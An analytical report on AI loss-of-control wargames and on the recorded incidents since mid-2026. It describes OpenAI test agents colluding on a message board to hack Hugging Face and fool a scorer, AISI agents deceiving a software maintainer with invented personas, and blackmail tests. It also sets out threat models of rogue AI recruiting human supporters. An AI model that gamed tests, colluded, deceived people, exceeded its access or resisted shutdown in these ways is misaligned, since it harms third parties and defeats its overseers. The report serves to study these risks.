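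Some exercises make the AI behave much more dramatically. In the Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon*, an AI interprets its goal of winning as destroying all its competitors, and prepares a first strike with the American nuclear arsenal. The human teams have less than a minute to stop it. This may teach players not to connect AI to nuclear weapons, but they have nothing to negotiate with an AI that has this goal, and the deadline rules out a long conflict.

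### What the games can show

Games are most useful for finding out which decisions and information matter. The responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible, so a government would need to know which was responsible before almost anything else. A single run can reveal a problem like this. When people with long experience in government don't know who could switch off the country's robots, that is good evidence that a plan is missing or that its intended users don't know about it.

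RAND justifies its exercises in similar terms. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. Introducing the series after 52 runs of nine scenarios, Rich Girven describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In a later report, Smith and colleagues compare 26 games from five loss-of-control scenarios and also ask which preparations the players thought necessary.

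Games provide little evidence of how often real officials would make a particular choice. If 70% of all possible groups would recommend a certain measure, four groups would all recommend it about a quarter of the time, so agreement across four runs doesn't show that nearly all groups would. The runs were also not fully independent, because every group heard much the same briefing from the same organisation. RAND slightly changed the scenario and the proposed courses of action between runs, which makes differences between the groups harder to interpret.

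A game also cannot show how likely its crisis is. Every Robot Insurgency group faced rogue agents because RAND wrote them into the second turn, so repeating the exercise would not provide evidence that such agents are likely. The game's outcomes also cannot correct a mistaken assumption in the script about what real agents would want or be able to do.

Some of these limits would be easier to work around if designers changed one thing at a time. RAND plans future runs in which players can trace the attack quickly, or in which the country has already protected its infrastructure. If players in those runs chose differently from earlier groups, the difference would help show which preparations are worth paying for. The comparison would be more convincing if designers assigned players to versions at random.

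Robot Insurgency covers only about a week, so it tests how a conflict might begin. Its players never have to decide whether to keep factories closed for a second winter, or what to do when an ally starts trading with the agents. A similar exercise could cover a longer period. If each round lasted half an hour, as in Adler's game, and represented three months, eight rounds would cover two years in four hours. The exercise would need rules for how each side replaces its losses, and other players to represent the AI side's human supporters, who could change their minds between rounds.

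## Incidents and agent communities observed so far

RAND scripted what the agents in Robot Insurgency did. During a test in July 2026, real AI agents formed a large working group within days, although nobody had told them to, and attacked a company. There is now some evidence for and against the scenarios' assumptions, but no published case yet shows such a group supporting itself or holding out against people trying to stop it.

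### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws in software. It had launched tens of thousands of them, each with its own task, and had meant to keep them apart. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. The investigators had over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They used AI systems for much of the analysis and say these were often unreliable, so some of their counts could be wrong.

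On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message for other agents and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages on what became a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Those 700 were 58% of the agents that used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. But the board's users were at most 6% of the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. METR studied only the agents that found the group, so these figures don't show that a typical agent would look for one.

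According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. The attack therefore required far less than the superintelligence that many of the scenarios assume.

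#### What the agents wanted

Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data as proof that it had exploited a particular flaw. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the right data for every task without exploiting anything. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the data. They spent most of their later work trying to fool this check. OpenAI hadn't included one, so they could have received full marks by submitting the data they already had.

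METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts are compatible because most agents had both motives, but METR's better explains why the group kept going after it had the right answers.

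None of the seven kinds of reason in METR's analysis was hostility to people or fear of shutdown. This is a problem for scenarios in which AI systems fight because humans might delete them, as in Saklakov's model and in Salib and Goldstein's. The behavior closest to the scenarios was a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login details, which 66 of the 100 agents showed. In many scenarios, AI systems collect resources because these would help with almost any goal, and the July agents did this for a goal as small as passing a test.

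Tasks that no model has ever solved seem to have triggered the behaviour. According to OpenAI's figures, they make up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The underlying cause was probably the research model's training. OpenAI found that the model had sometimes received rewards for getting results by unintended means, and that such behaviour increased over at least one training run. The model also rarely gave up, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

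#### How the group worked

The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work to others. Agents also agreed on rules for shared equipment, such as naming an owner, asking others to hold off, and allowing vetoes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically.

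The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead because none of them had answered. Another complained that somebody had changed shared files despite its request to leave them alone. Even so, METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

Some of these depended on agents that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. One volunteer agreed to end its run even though it had a very large budget left. This supports the idea that copies of one model will cooperate if they care about a result and not about their own survival. But many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they expected to lose little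 by volunteering. Another agent cancelled its experiment minutes before the end because the experiment might have spoiled the agent's own result.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Most carried on, including one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. This loyalty to the group matters for Karnofsky's question of whether governments could rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. In July, hundreds of agents saw misconduct and none reported it to a human, though they had no obvious channel for doing so.

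Agents in the group could also restrain each other. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put this to the board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped it.

Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the same findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to deceive the scorer. In at least 96 of the records, agents had falsified some entries, all in small and easily noticed tests. An AI side that hides from people for months, as in *AI 2027* and the story about Sable, would need to keep secrets much more consistently.

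#### How people found out and stopped it

The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Those whose reasoning METR describes did little in response. One decided to wait because it mistook the lockout for an overloaded server, and another told the board that its login no longer worked.

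At first, neither company knew who was behind the attack. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, after an alert inside OpenAI that had seemed unrelated, the two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. This was nine days after the break-in began, slightly longer than the week that the same discovery takes in RAND's script. It was an easy case, because the attackers weren't trying to frame anyone and their owner was willing to admit they were its own.

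Agents had already used a similar board in May, during training. OpenAI's responders noticed one in late June and decided they didn't need to stop the test. After an outage in early July they took the affected system offline, and its replacement contained none of the old messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had built a new board. In Ånestrand's story, people also keep removing agents that keep coming back, but his agents come back by themselves, while the July agents could start again only because OpenAI restarted the tests.

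### Pressure on a human maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had allowed them to use the internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of their 43 runs (about a fifth). The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

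In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press for approval. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent files and messages to other people to try to get them or their AI tools to run the code.

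This is the closest recorded case to fictional scenes in which an AI recruits people who don't know what they are working for. It shows that a current model will try this without being told to deceive anyone. The attempt failed against one careful person, but that is little evidence of how it would go with thousands of people, some of them careless. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

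One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and files it had left behind. Most of the help passed from one run to the next, so the agents never had a conversation like the one on OpenAI's board. To end this kind of cooperation, someone would have to find and remove what earlier agents had left, not just stop the agents still running.

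In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But in some runs, agents did so even when they had everything they needed. Impossible tasks therefore make such behaviour more likely but don't fully explain it.

AISI warns that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and had switched off some of the models' usual safety filters. It can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with the real world. If an agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its deception was just as risky for the maintainer, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would treat people it knew to be real.

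### The record since August

OpenAI and Anthropic have since admitted to more incidents than they first reported. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used ten websites as message boards besides the German one that Clark describes. These included a teacher's chemistry site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. The agents left notes for one another in places that anyone could edit, much as spammers do, and didn't hack the sites.

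Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models. Meta, Google and Anthropic have also acknowledged incidents, which they blamed on test environments mistakenly connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had got around restrictions. Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* adds that the Australian prime minister accused OpenAI's agents of getting into non-public files of the country's health insurance system in June. The Australian Senate then asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. Agents had also probed several American government websites, apparently without stealing private data.

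A newer case became public in November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training meant to make models resist hidden malicious instructions, but isn't sure. The agent acted alone and apparently had no longer-term plan.

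Judging by these reports, small incidents seem fairly common when companies test capable agents, and the true number is probably higher than reported. Anthropic's first search through 141,000 records missed one incident because it relied on an AI agent. But most of the reports concern test agents, which had fewer safeguards than the agents ordinary users get. OpenAI found that using the setup and instructions of its public product could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure in the July test more than a hundredfold, but widespread use could cancel out that reduction. If one test agent in 20 misbehaved and the rate in ordinary use were a hundred times lower, a million agents would still produce 500 cases.

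The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how far such incidents support the claim in its title. The answer depends partly on what counts as loss of control. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term when humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For more than a week in July, OpenAI failed to constrain agents whose attack it hadn't noticed. Within hours of discovering the attack, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders used for messages. Shutting down every copy of the research model took several more days. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this a significant loss of control because agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The incident still falls well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*,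 under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Unlike the agents at OpenAI and AISI, which had a task to finish, agents on Moltbook could talk about anything. Within days, they appeared to have founded a religion, invented a private language and published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. If they had done this on their own, Moltbook would have been the first large AI-only community, and part of it would have been hostile to humans.

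In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of the activity on Moltbook came from people. Moltbook's agents normally wake up at fixed intervals of four hours or more and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post breaks this rhythm. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. A value below 0.5 means regular posting, which suggests that the agent was acting on its own, and a value above 1 suggests human involvement.

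Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had attracted worldwide attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with irregular timing or other signs of human involvement, one to suggestions built into the site, and one to an account with mixed signs.

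Timing is an imperfect test. An agent will also post irregularly if its owner switches the computer off at night, and one that posts at regular intervals may be acting out a hostile character that its owner wrote. Li's other signs of human influence, such as advertising language, didn't match the timing at all. He takes this to mean that the signs and the timing measure different things, but it also means the signs don't confirm his classification.

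Better support comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, after which people had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The agents that had originally looked autonomous were the part of Moltbook most like an AI-only community, and three quarters of them never reappeared in Li's data once people had to reconnect them.

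The number of agents was misleading too. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them, an average of 88 each. Four agents wrote 32% of the comments Li collected. A newspaper or intelligence service that took such figures at face value could badly overestimate the size of an AI movement, as could a government deciding whether to act against one.

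#### Norms and hostility

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month, found that they adopted the style of the group they were posting in and objected when others broke its norms. Angry early posts led to more conflict in the replies. But agents rarely escalated quarrels and usually stopped responding, whereas people arguing online often escalate.

*Form Without Function* (2026) cites Manik and Wang's earlier study of 39,026 posts. About 18% contained language urging others to act, while toxic replies were rare. Manik and Wang infer that the agents regulated themselves. A simpler explanation is that developers train language models to be polite, and they stay polite when they talk to each other. *Form Without Function* also objects that this kind of study doesn't test whether the groups work as communities, for instance by staying on topic or keeping up a conversation.

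Other findings suggest that the agents mostly didn't interact socially. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. Autonomous agents returned one another's attention 23 times less often than people do on human social networks. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses the term "illusion of sociality" for the gap between how much agents post and how little social substance their posts have.

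OpenAI's agents cooperated far better than Moltbook's, even though OpenAI had tried to keep its agents apart and Moltbook had brought its agents together. This is most likely because OpenAI's agents ran almost entirely on one model, had similar tasks and could use each other's results immediately. One researcher also told METR that these agents had in some cases learned to collaborate during training. In the scenarios, an AI group is therefore more likely to form around a practical problem than around an identity or a grievance, and agents that ask each other for help with their work may be more dangerous than agents that write manifestos.

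### What the record doesn't contain

No agent group on record has paid its own running costs, so the self-financing population in METR's threat model remains hypothetical. OpenAI paid to run the July agents, and each one stopped when its budget ran out or OpenAI's systems ended it. A few agents traded favours, such as watching each other's files, but METR mentions no payments. On Moltbook, cryptocurrency promotion came mostly from agents that people seemed to be directing.

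Agents in such a population would also have to complete several steps in a row. Suppose an agent has to earn money, rent a server, copy its model there and keep the copy running, and succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It will then complete all four only about 41% of the time, even before hosting firms start checking identities more strictly.

Lasting shared goals are missing too. The July group shared an objective, but it was a test result that would have stopped mattering once the test ended. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A reader suggested in a comment that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. Both could be right, because agents without long-term aims can still do a lot of damage. But such agents have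 no reason to keep a conflict going for years.

The group's methods outlasted its members. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and began signing messages too. The agents that built the July board also ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier boards existed, so it may have learned the habit then. In the scenarios, an AI group usually survives as running copies or hidden files. But even if no individual agent survived or wanted revenge, a group could re-form because its notes were still online or because the next model had learned in training to look for partners.

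No AI group has held servers, money or territory against determined human opposition. The July agents kept some access for days, but mostly because nobody was looking for them. When OpenAI and AISI acted, they controlled the computers the agents ran on and could switch them off. Nobody knows how the agents would have behaved if they had noticed a shutdown coming and had somewhere else to go. METR didn't examine whether they would have done anything more harmful under different circumstances.

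The record also contains no mixed community. People set the July agents' tasks and paid for them, but nobody is known to have joined the agents' side once the attack began. People were behind many of the agents on Moltbook, mostly to attract attention or make money. As far as published accounts show, no one has yet sheltered an AI system from a shutdown, given it servers out of loyalty or refused an order to switch it off.

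## Evidence on humans who might support an AI side

Most of the longer scenarios need people who would side with AI systems in a fight, and they assume five kinds of supporter:

- people whom an AI side pays
- people whom it deceives or coerces
- people with an emotional attachment to an AI system
- people who believe that AI systems have rights, or that AI should succeed humanity
- factions that want an ally against human rivals

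How much each kind of supporter would prolong a conflict depends partly on what would make them leave. Paid helpers can leave once they are no longer paid, and deceived helpers can leave once they learn the truth. Believers and factions might stay much longer.

### Paid helpers

People already accept jobs from AI agents, though usually with a company backing the agent. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes a shop whose owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also got employees' schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders. According to Fortune (2026), the shop's two full-time workers are legally employed by Andon Labs, the company running the experiment, which guarantees their pay. The case therefore doesn't show whether people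 would work for an AI without that backing.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some of the first tasks, including holding up a sign in a crowded place for $100, taking photographs for $5 and collecting a registered package. The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* cites the site's own figures of more than 81,000 registered workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand people per agent. By December, RentAHuman was advertising over 787,000 profiles, but profiles are free to create and don't show that their owners have ever done a task.

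It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI agents. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026) reports that people often seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks themselves. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) collected all 303 public task records on one day in February and distinguished tasks posted through an agent connection from those posted in a web browser, but a person may still have told the agent what to post.

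*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that sites where AI agents can hire people make the agents capable of physical crimes, because a hired person can drive, carry things and meet people. The worker might not know what the job is for, since a task like collecting a package looks harmless whatever is inside.

An AI employer can't watch its workers, however, so it has to ask for proof. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, for the evidence that requesters demand. To provide it, workers can have to reveal their identity or location, or use a personal account. In a conflict, if a worker sent an AI side photographs and location records to prove that its generator had been repaired, those records would also help the police find the generator. The AI side would have to either accept that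 risk or trust strangers without proof.

Paid helpers seem the easiest to recruit and are probably the least reliable under pressure. They would keep helping as long as the pay made up for the risk of arrest and the AI side could still move money.

### Persuasion and deception

The best evidence on how well AI systems could recruit people through conversation is a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

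The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points more than the control chat. They were more persuasive than every group of humans, even though most of the humans could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
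| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Some of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, but they were still about 4 points behind. Their disadvantage vanished only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed. The AI's strength seems to come from the number of claims it makes, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

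In the fourth experiment, participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, talking to a canvasser increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hiding a server would be a much bigger step than donating in this experiment, in which volunteers gave up at most a pound for a famous charity. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable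 effect on a new decision to donate.

An AI side that relied on persuasion would therefore have to keep talking to its supporters, which would take few resources as long as communications stayed open. It would also have to accept that some people would report it. If it approached 100,000 people, and one in a thousand agreed to help while one in a hundred told the authorities, it would gain 100 helpers and prompt 1,000 reports. A rogue population that people already know about could withstand those reports, but a hidden superintelligence like Sable could not. The human coalition could use the same persuasive systems to win people back if it could trust those systems.

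Evidence on deception is thinner. In the clearest case, the agent in AISI's tests used invented people to pressure a software maintainer, without success. The evidence on coercion comes mostly from staged tests, such as those Anthropic published in 2025, in which models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. A real person blackmailed into helping an AI side would want it to lose, so blackmail suits single favours better than years of service.

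### Attachment to a model

OpenAI has twice withdrawn GPT-4o, a model that some of its users loved, from ChatGPT. It first removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it within days after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. It announced a second withdrawal in late January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages up to March 2026. Posting was heaviest around the second withdrawal, which the protest did not reverse.

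About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and many gave two. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the way the model answered, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. About 11% of the interpretable posts were mainly about collective action, such as petitions. The accounts averaged about ten posts each, so this was a small and committed group among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

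Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first week of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work. Posts that complained about the removal of choice used the language of rights more often. Lai treats this as a correlation, but it suggests a practical problem for a human coalition. Deleting every advanced model at once would anger people attached to systems that had taken no part in the conflict, and it would also remove their choice, which seems to provoke them most.

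The reaction extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares English and Japanese comments, includes a comment from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be able to choose the old model again.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that such attachment is a safety problem, because a model that responds well to emotions can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. This can happen without the model planning it, since training that makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to could also give it defenders. The August protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months.

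Users of companion apps have reacted to similar losses with grief. When the app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service and others mourned it as dead, according to a study summarised by Lai. Users of the app Replika felt betrayed in 2023, when its maker removed erotic role-play. Users of both apps were often attached to a particular character, and some thought it could move to another service. A rogue system might exploit this by offering to run people's lost companions, although nobody has reported a case.

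### People who spread a persona

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes the closest thing so far to a mixed community of humans and AIs formed out of attachment. Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and found a pattern that was almost absent before January 2025 and began spreading quickly that April. A user reports that a chatbot has "awakened" as a named character. The user and the character then post together as a "dyad", and the chatbot writes more and more of the posts. Most cases started with GPT-4o, though users often moved the character to other companies' models.

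Many of these pairs worked on projects such as founding forums, campaigning for AI rights and writing texts that they hoped would end up in the training data of later models. They also published prompts meant to produce similar characters for other people, which they called seeds, and files that would let a particular character continue on another model, which Lopez calls spores. A few wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, but Lopez found these plans very silly. In one exchange, two chatbots switched to an encoding that their users probably couldn't read. When Lopez decoded the messages, she found a commitment to non-violence.

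Lopez considers whether the characters might be something like friends in a bad position, parasites that spread because they please the people they harm, or the early steps of a deliberate takeover. She thinks parasitism, mostly unplanned, is the most likely. A commenter objected that she had said too little about what the users believed. If users think they are helping sentient beings in distress, the commenter argued, their behaviour looks like misguided altruism, and there is no need to compare them to infected hosts. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed feeling important, and that a parasite's host can be quite happy.

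The commenter's point matters for a conflict because people who act on a belief can defend it, recruit for it and keep it after the chatbot is gone. But many users seem to have lost interest. Lopez saw activity fall from August 2025, which she attributes largely to the withdrawal of GPT-4o. People gradually went back to posting about their earlier hobbies. A community that shrinks when a company changes a product would be a weak base for an insurgency.

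Her evidence includes no count of cases, so it doesn't show how common the pattern was or how fast it declined. She looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, which makes her cases look more alike than a random sample would. She also saw mainly what people posted and few full conversations, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot began a project. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up by another writer, calls the discussion so far mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

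The users saved text describing a character, but only OpenAI had the files needed to run GPT-4o. If anyone could have downloaded the model, they could have kept it running whatever OpenAI decided.

### Belief in AI rights

Support for AI rights is already fairly common in surveys when the question is about sentient AI. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, ran its AIMS survey with 1,232 US adults in 2021 and two more samples of about 1,100 each in 2023, with margins of error of about three points. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI systems deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. The 20% support for AI rights in Ånestrand's story therefore doesn't look exaggerated.

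The answers depend heavily on the condition in the question, though, because someone can want rights for sentient AI and think that no existing system is sentient. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, a study of attitudes to legal protection, notes that earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand mostly found only a minority in favour of any legal rights for robots.

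People who use AI for emotional support don't seem to agree on AI rights either. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports on 353 people who had used AI this way. In September 2025, 38% of them wanted limited rights for some very advanced systems, and 34% wanted none for any system. Only 8% thought advanced AI should eventually have rights similar to humans'.

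Survey results also depend on who answers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative sample with people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, and found substantial differences. Studies of attitudes to AI that rely on such websites may therefore not represent the general public.

People who believe in AI rights may still not support a rogue AI. Salib and Goldstein, for example, propose rights for AI systems because they want to prevent a war. A government that offered AI systems some legal protection might win over many of the 38%, who would then have less reason to support an AI side that attacked it.

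### Belief in AI as a successor

Some people welcome a future in which AI replaces humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that this is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority can decide for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will tend to gain resources and power. He thinks people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison in the 1980s, when he called such machines "mind children".

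Sutton and Moravec's moral argument is that what makes humanity valuable, such as knowledge and creativity, doesn't depend on human biology. Parents don't usually want their children to obey them for ever, and on this view keeping a greater mind in permanent service would be just as wrong. Critics answer that children share much of their parents' nature while an AI system might share none of it, so the succession could end everything the two of them value. The claim that succession will happen also doesn't show that it would be good.

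Most of this writing describes a handover and gives no reason to start a war. Someone who thinks AI will prevail anyway has little need to risk prison for it. Others care a lot about which AI takes over. The writer Daniel Faggella wants a "worthy successor" with a rich mental life, and supports international coordination because a careless race might produce something worthless. By that standard, he would have to oppose an AI side that cared only about passing tests. De Garis's Cosmists, who would kill for the right to build superintelligent machines, have few obvious counterparts among today's public defenders of succession.

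### Factions with human enemies

Supporters of the last kind don't have to like AI. In a 2020 essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for an AI takeover, Kokotajlo argued that small forces with moderately better technology and experience had conquered much larger societies, partly by exploiting their divisions. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. By the time he took the Aztec capital two years later, most of his army came from local peoples, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had been at war with the Aztecs for generations.

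The comparison explains why a faction might join an outsider that endangers everyone. The Tlaxcalans had a familiar enemy next door and couldn't foresee what Spanish rule would become. In the AI Futures Project's story, the governments that host Agent-4 are similarly motivated by fear of American dominance.

Modern governments would know more than the Tlaxcalans did, because they have read about conquest and about rogue AI. They could also rent or steal an AI system that obeys them. An alliance with an uncontrolled system makes most sense for a faction that can't get a controlled one of similar quality, so export bans and monopolies on advanced AI would create possible allies for a rogue system.

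No faction is known to have allied with AI systems, so the evidence is historical and indirect. Factions would probably prolong a conflict more than any other supporters, because they have their own weapons, territory and police, and would have a reason to continue even after everyone knew that their allies were AI systems.

### From sympathy to fighting

Almost all the recorded support for AI systems consists of words. #keep4o users wrote posts and circulated petitions, and Lopez's pairs founded forums. Neither Wu nor Lai reports that anyone attacked OpenAI or broke into its systems to save the model. Around the second withdrawal, posting rose and then gradually fell. That withdrawal was a fairly good test of whether supporters would go beyond words, because the campaigners had two weeks' warning, a previous success and a clear opponent.

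People might act differently if more were at stake. Losing a chatbot is painful, but people fight mainly when their lives, homes or livelihoods are in danger. In Critch's story of the production web, people side with automated companies because those companies feed them. Studies of attachment don't capture this kind of dependence, which could lead even people who dislike AI to defend it.

An AI side also doesn't need its human supporters to fight. An employee of a hosting firm could help by not asking who rents the servers, and a user could help by keeping a copy of a banned model. Suppose that 38% of a country's 250 million adults support rights for AI and that one in a thousand of those supporters would break the law to protect an AI system. That would be 95,000 people, more than enough to preserve copies. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, and the surveys don't measure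 how many supporters would actually break the law.

### Violence against AI companies

Scenarios usually assume that hostility to AI also grows, and there is some evidence of violence by people hostile to it. Early on 10 April 2026, according to US prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a firebomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to the prosecutors' account in Dawn's *US prosecutors say OpenAI firebomber was trying to kill boss Sam Altman*, he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found kerosene and a document that called for the killing of AI executives and listed names and addresses.

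The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder, but these are still allegations. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that details about his mental health also emerged in court.

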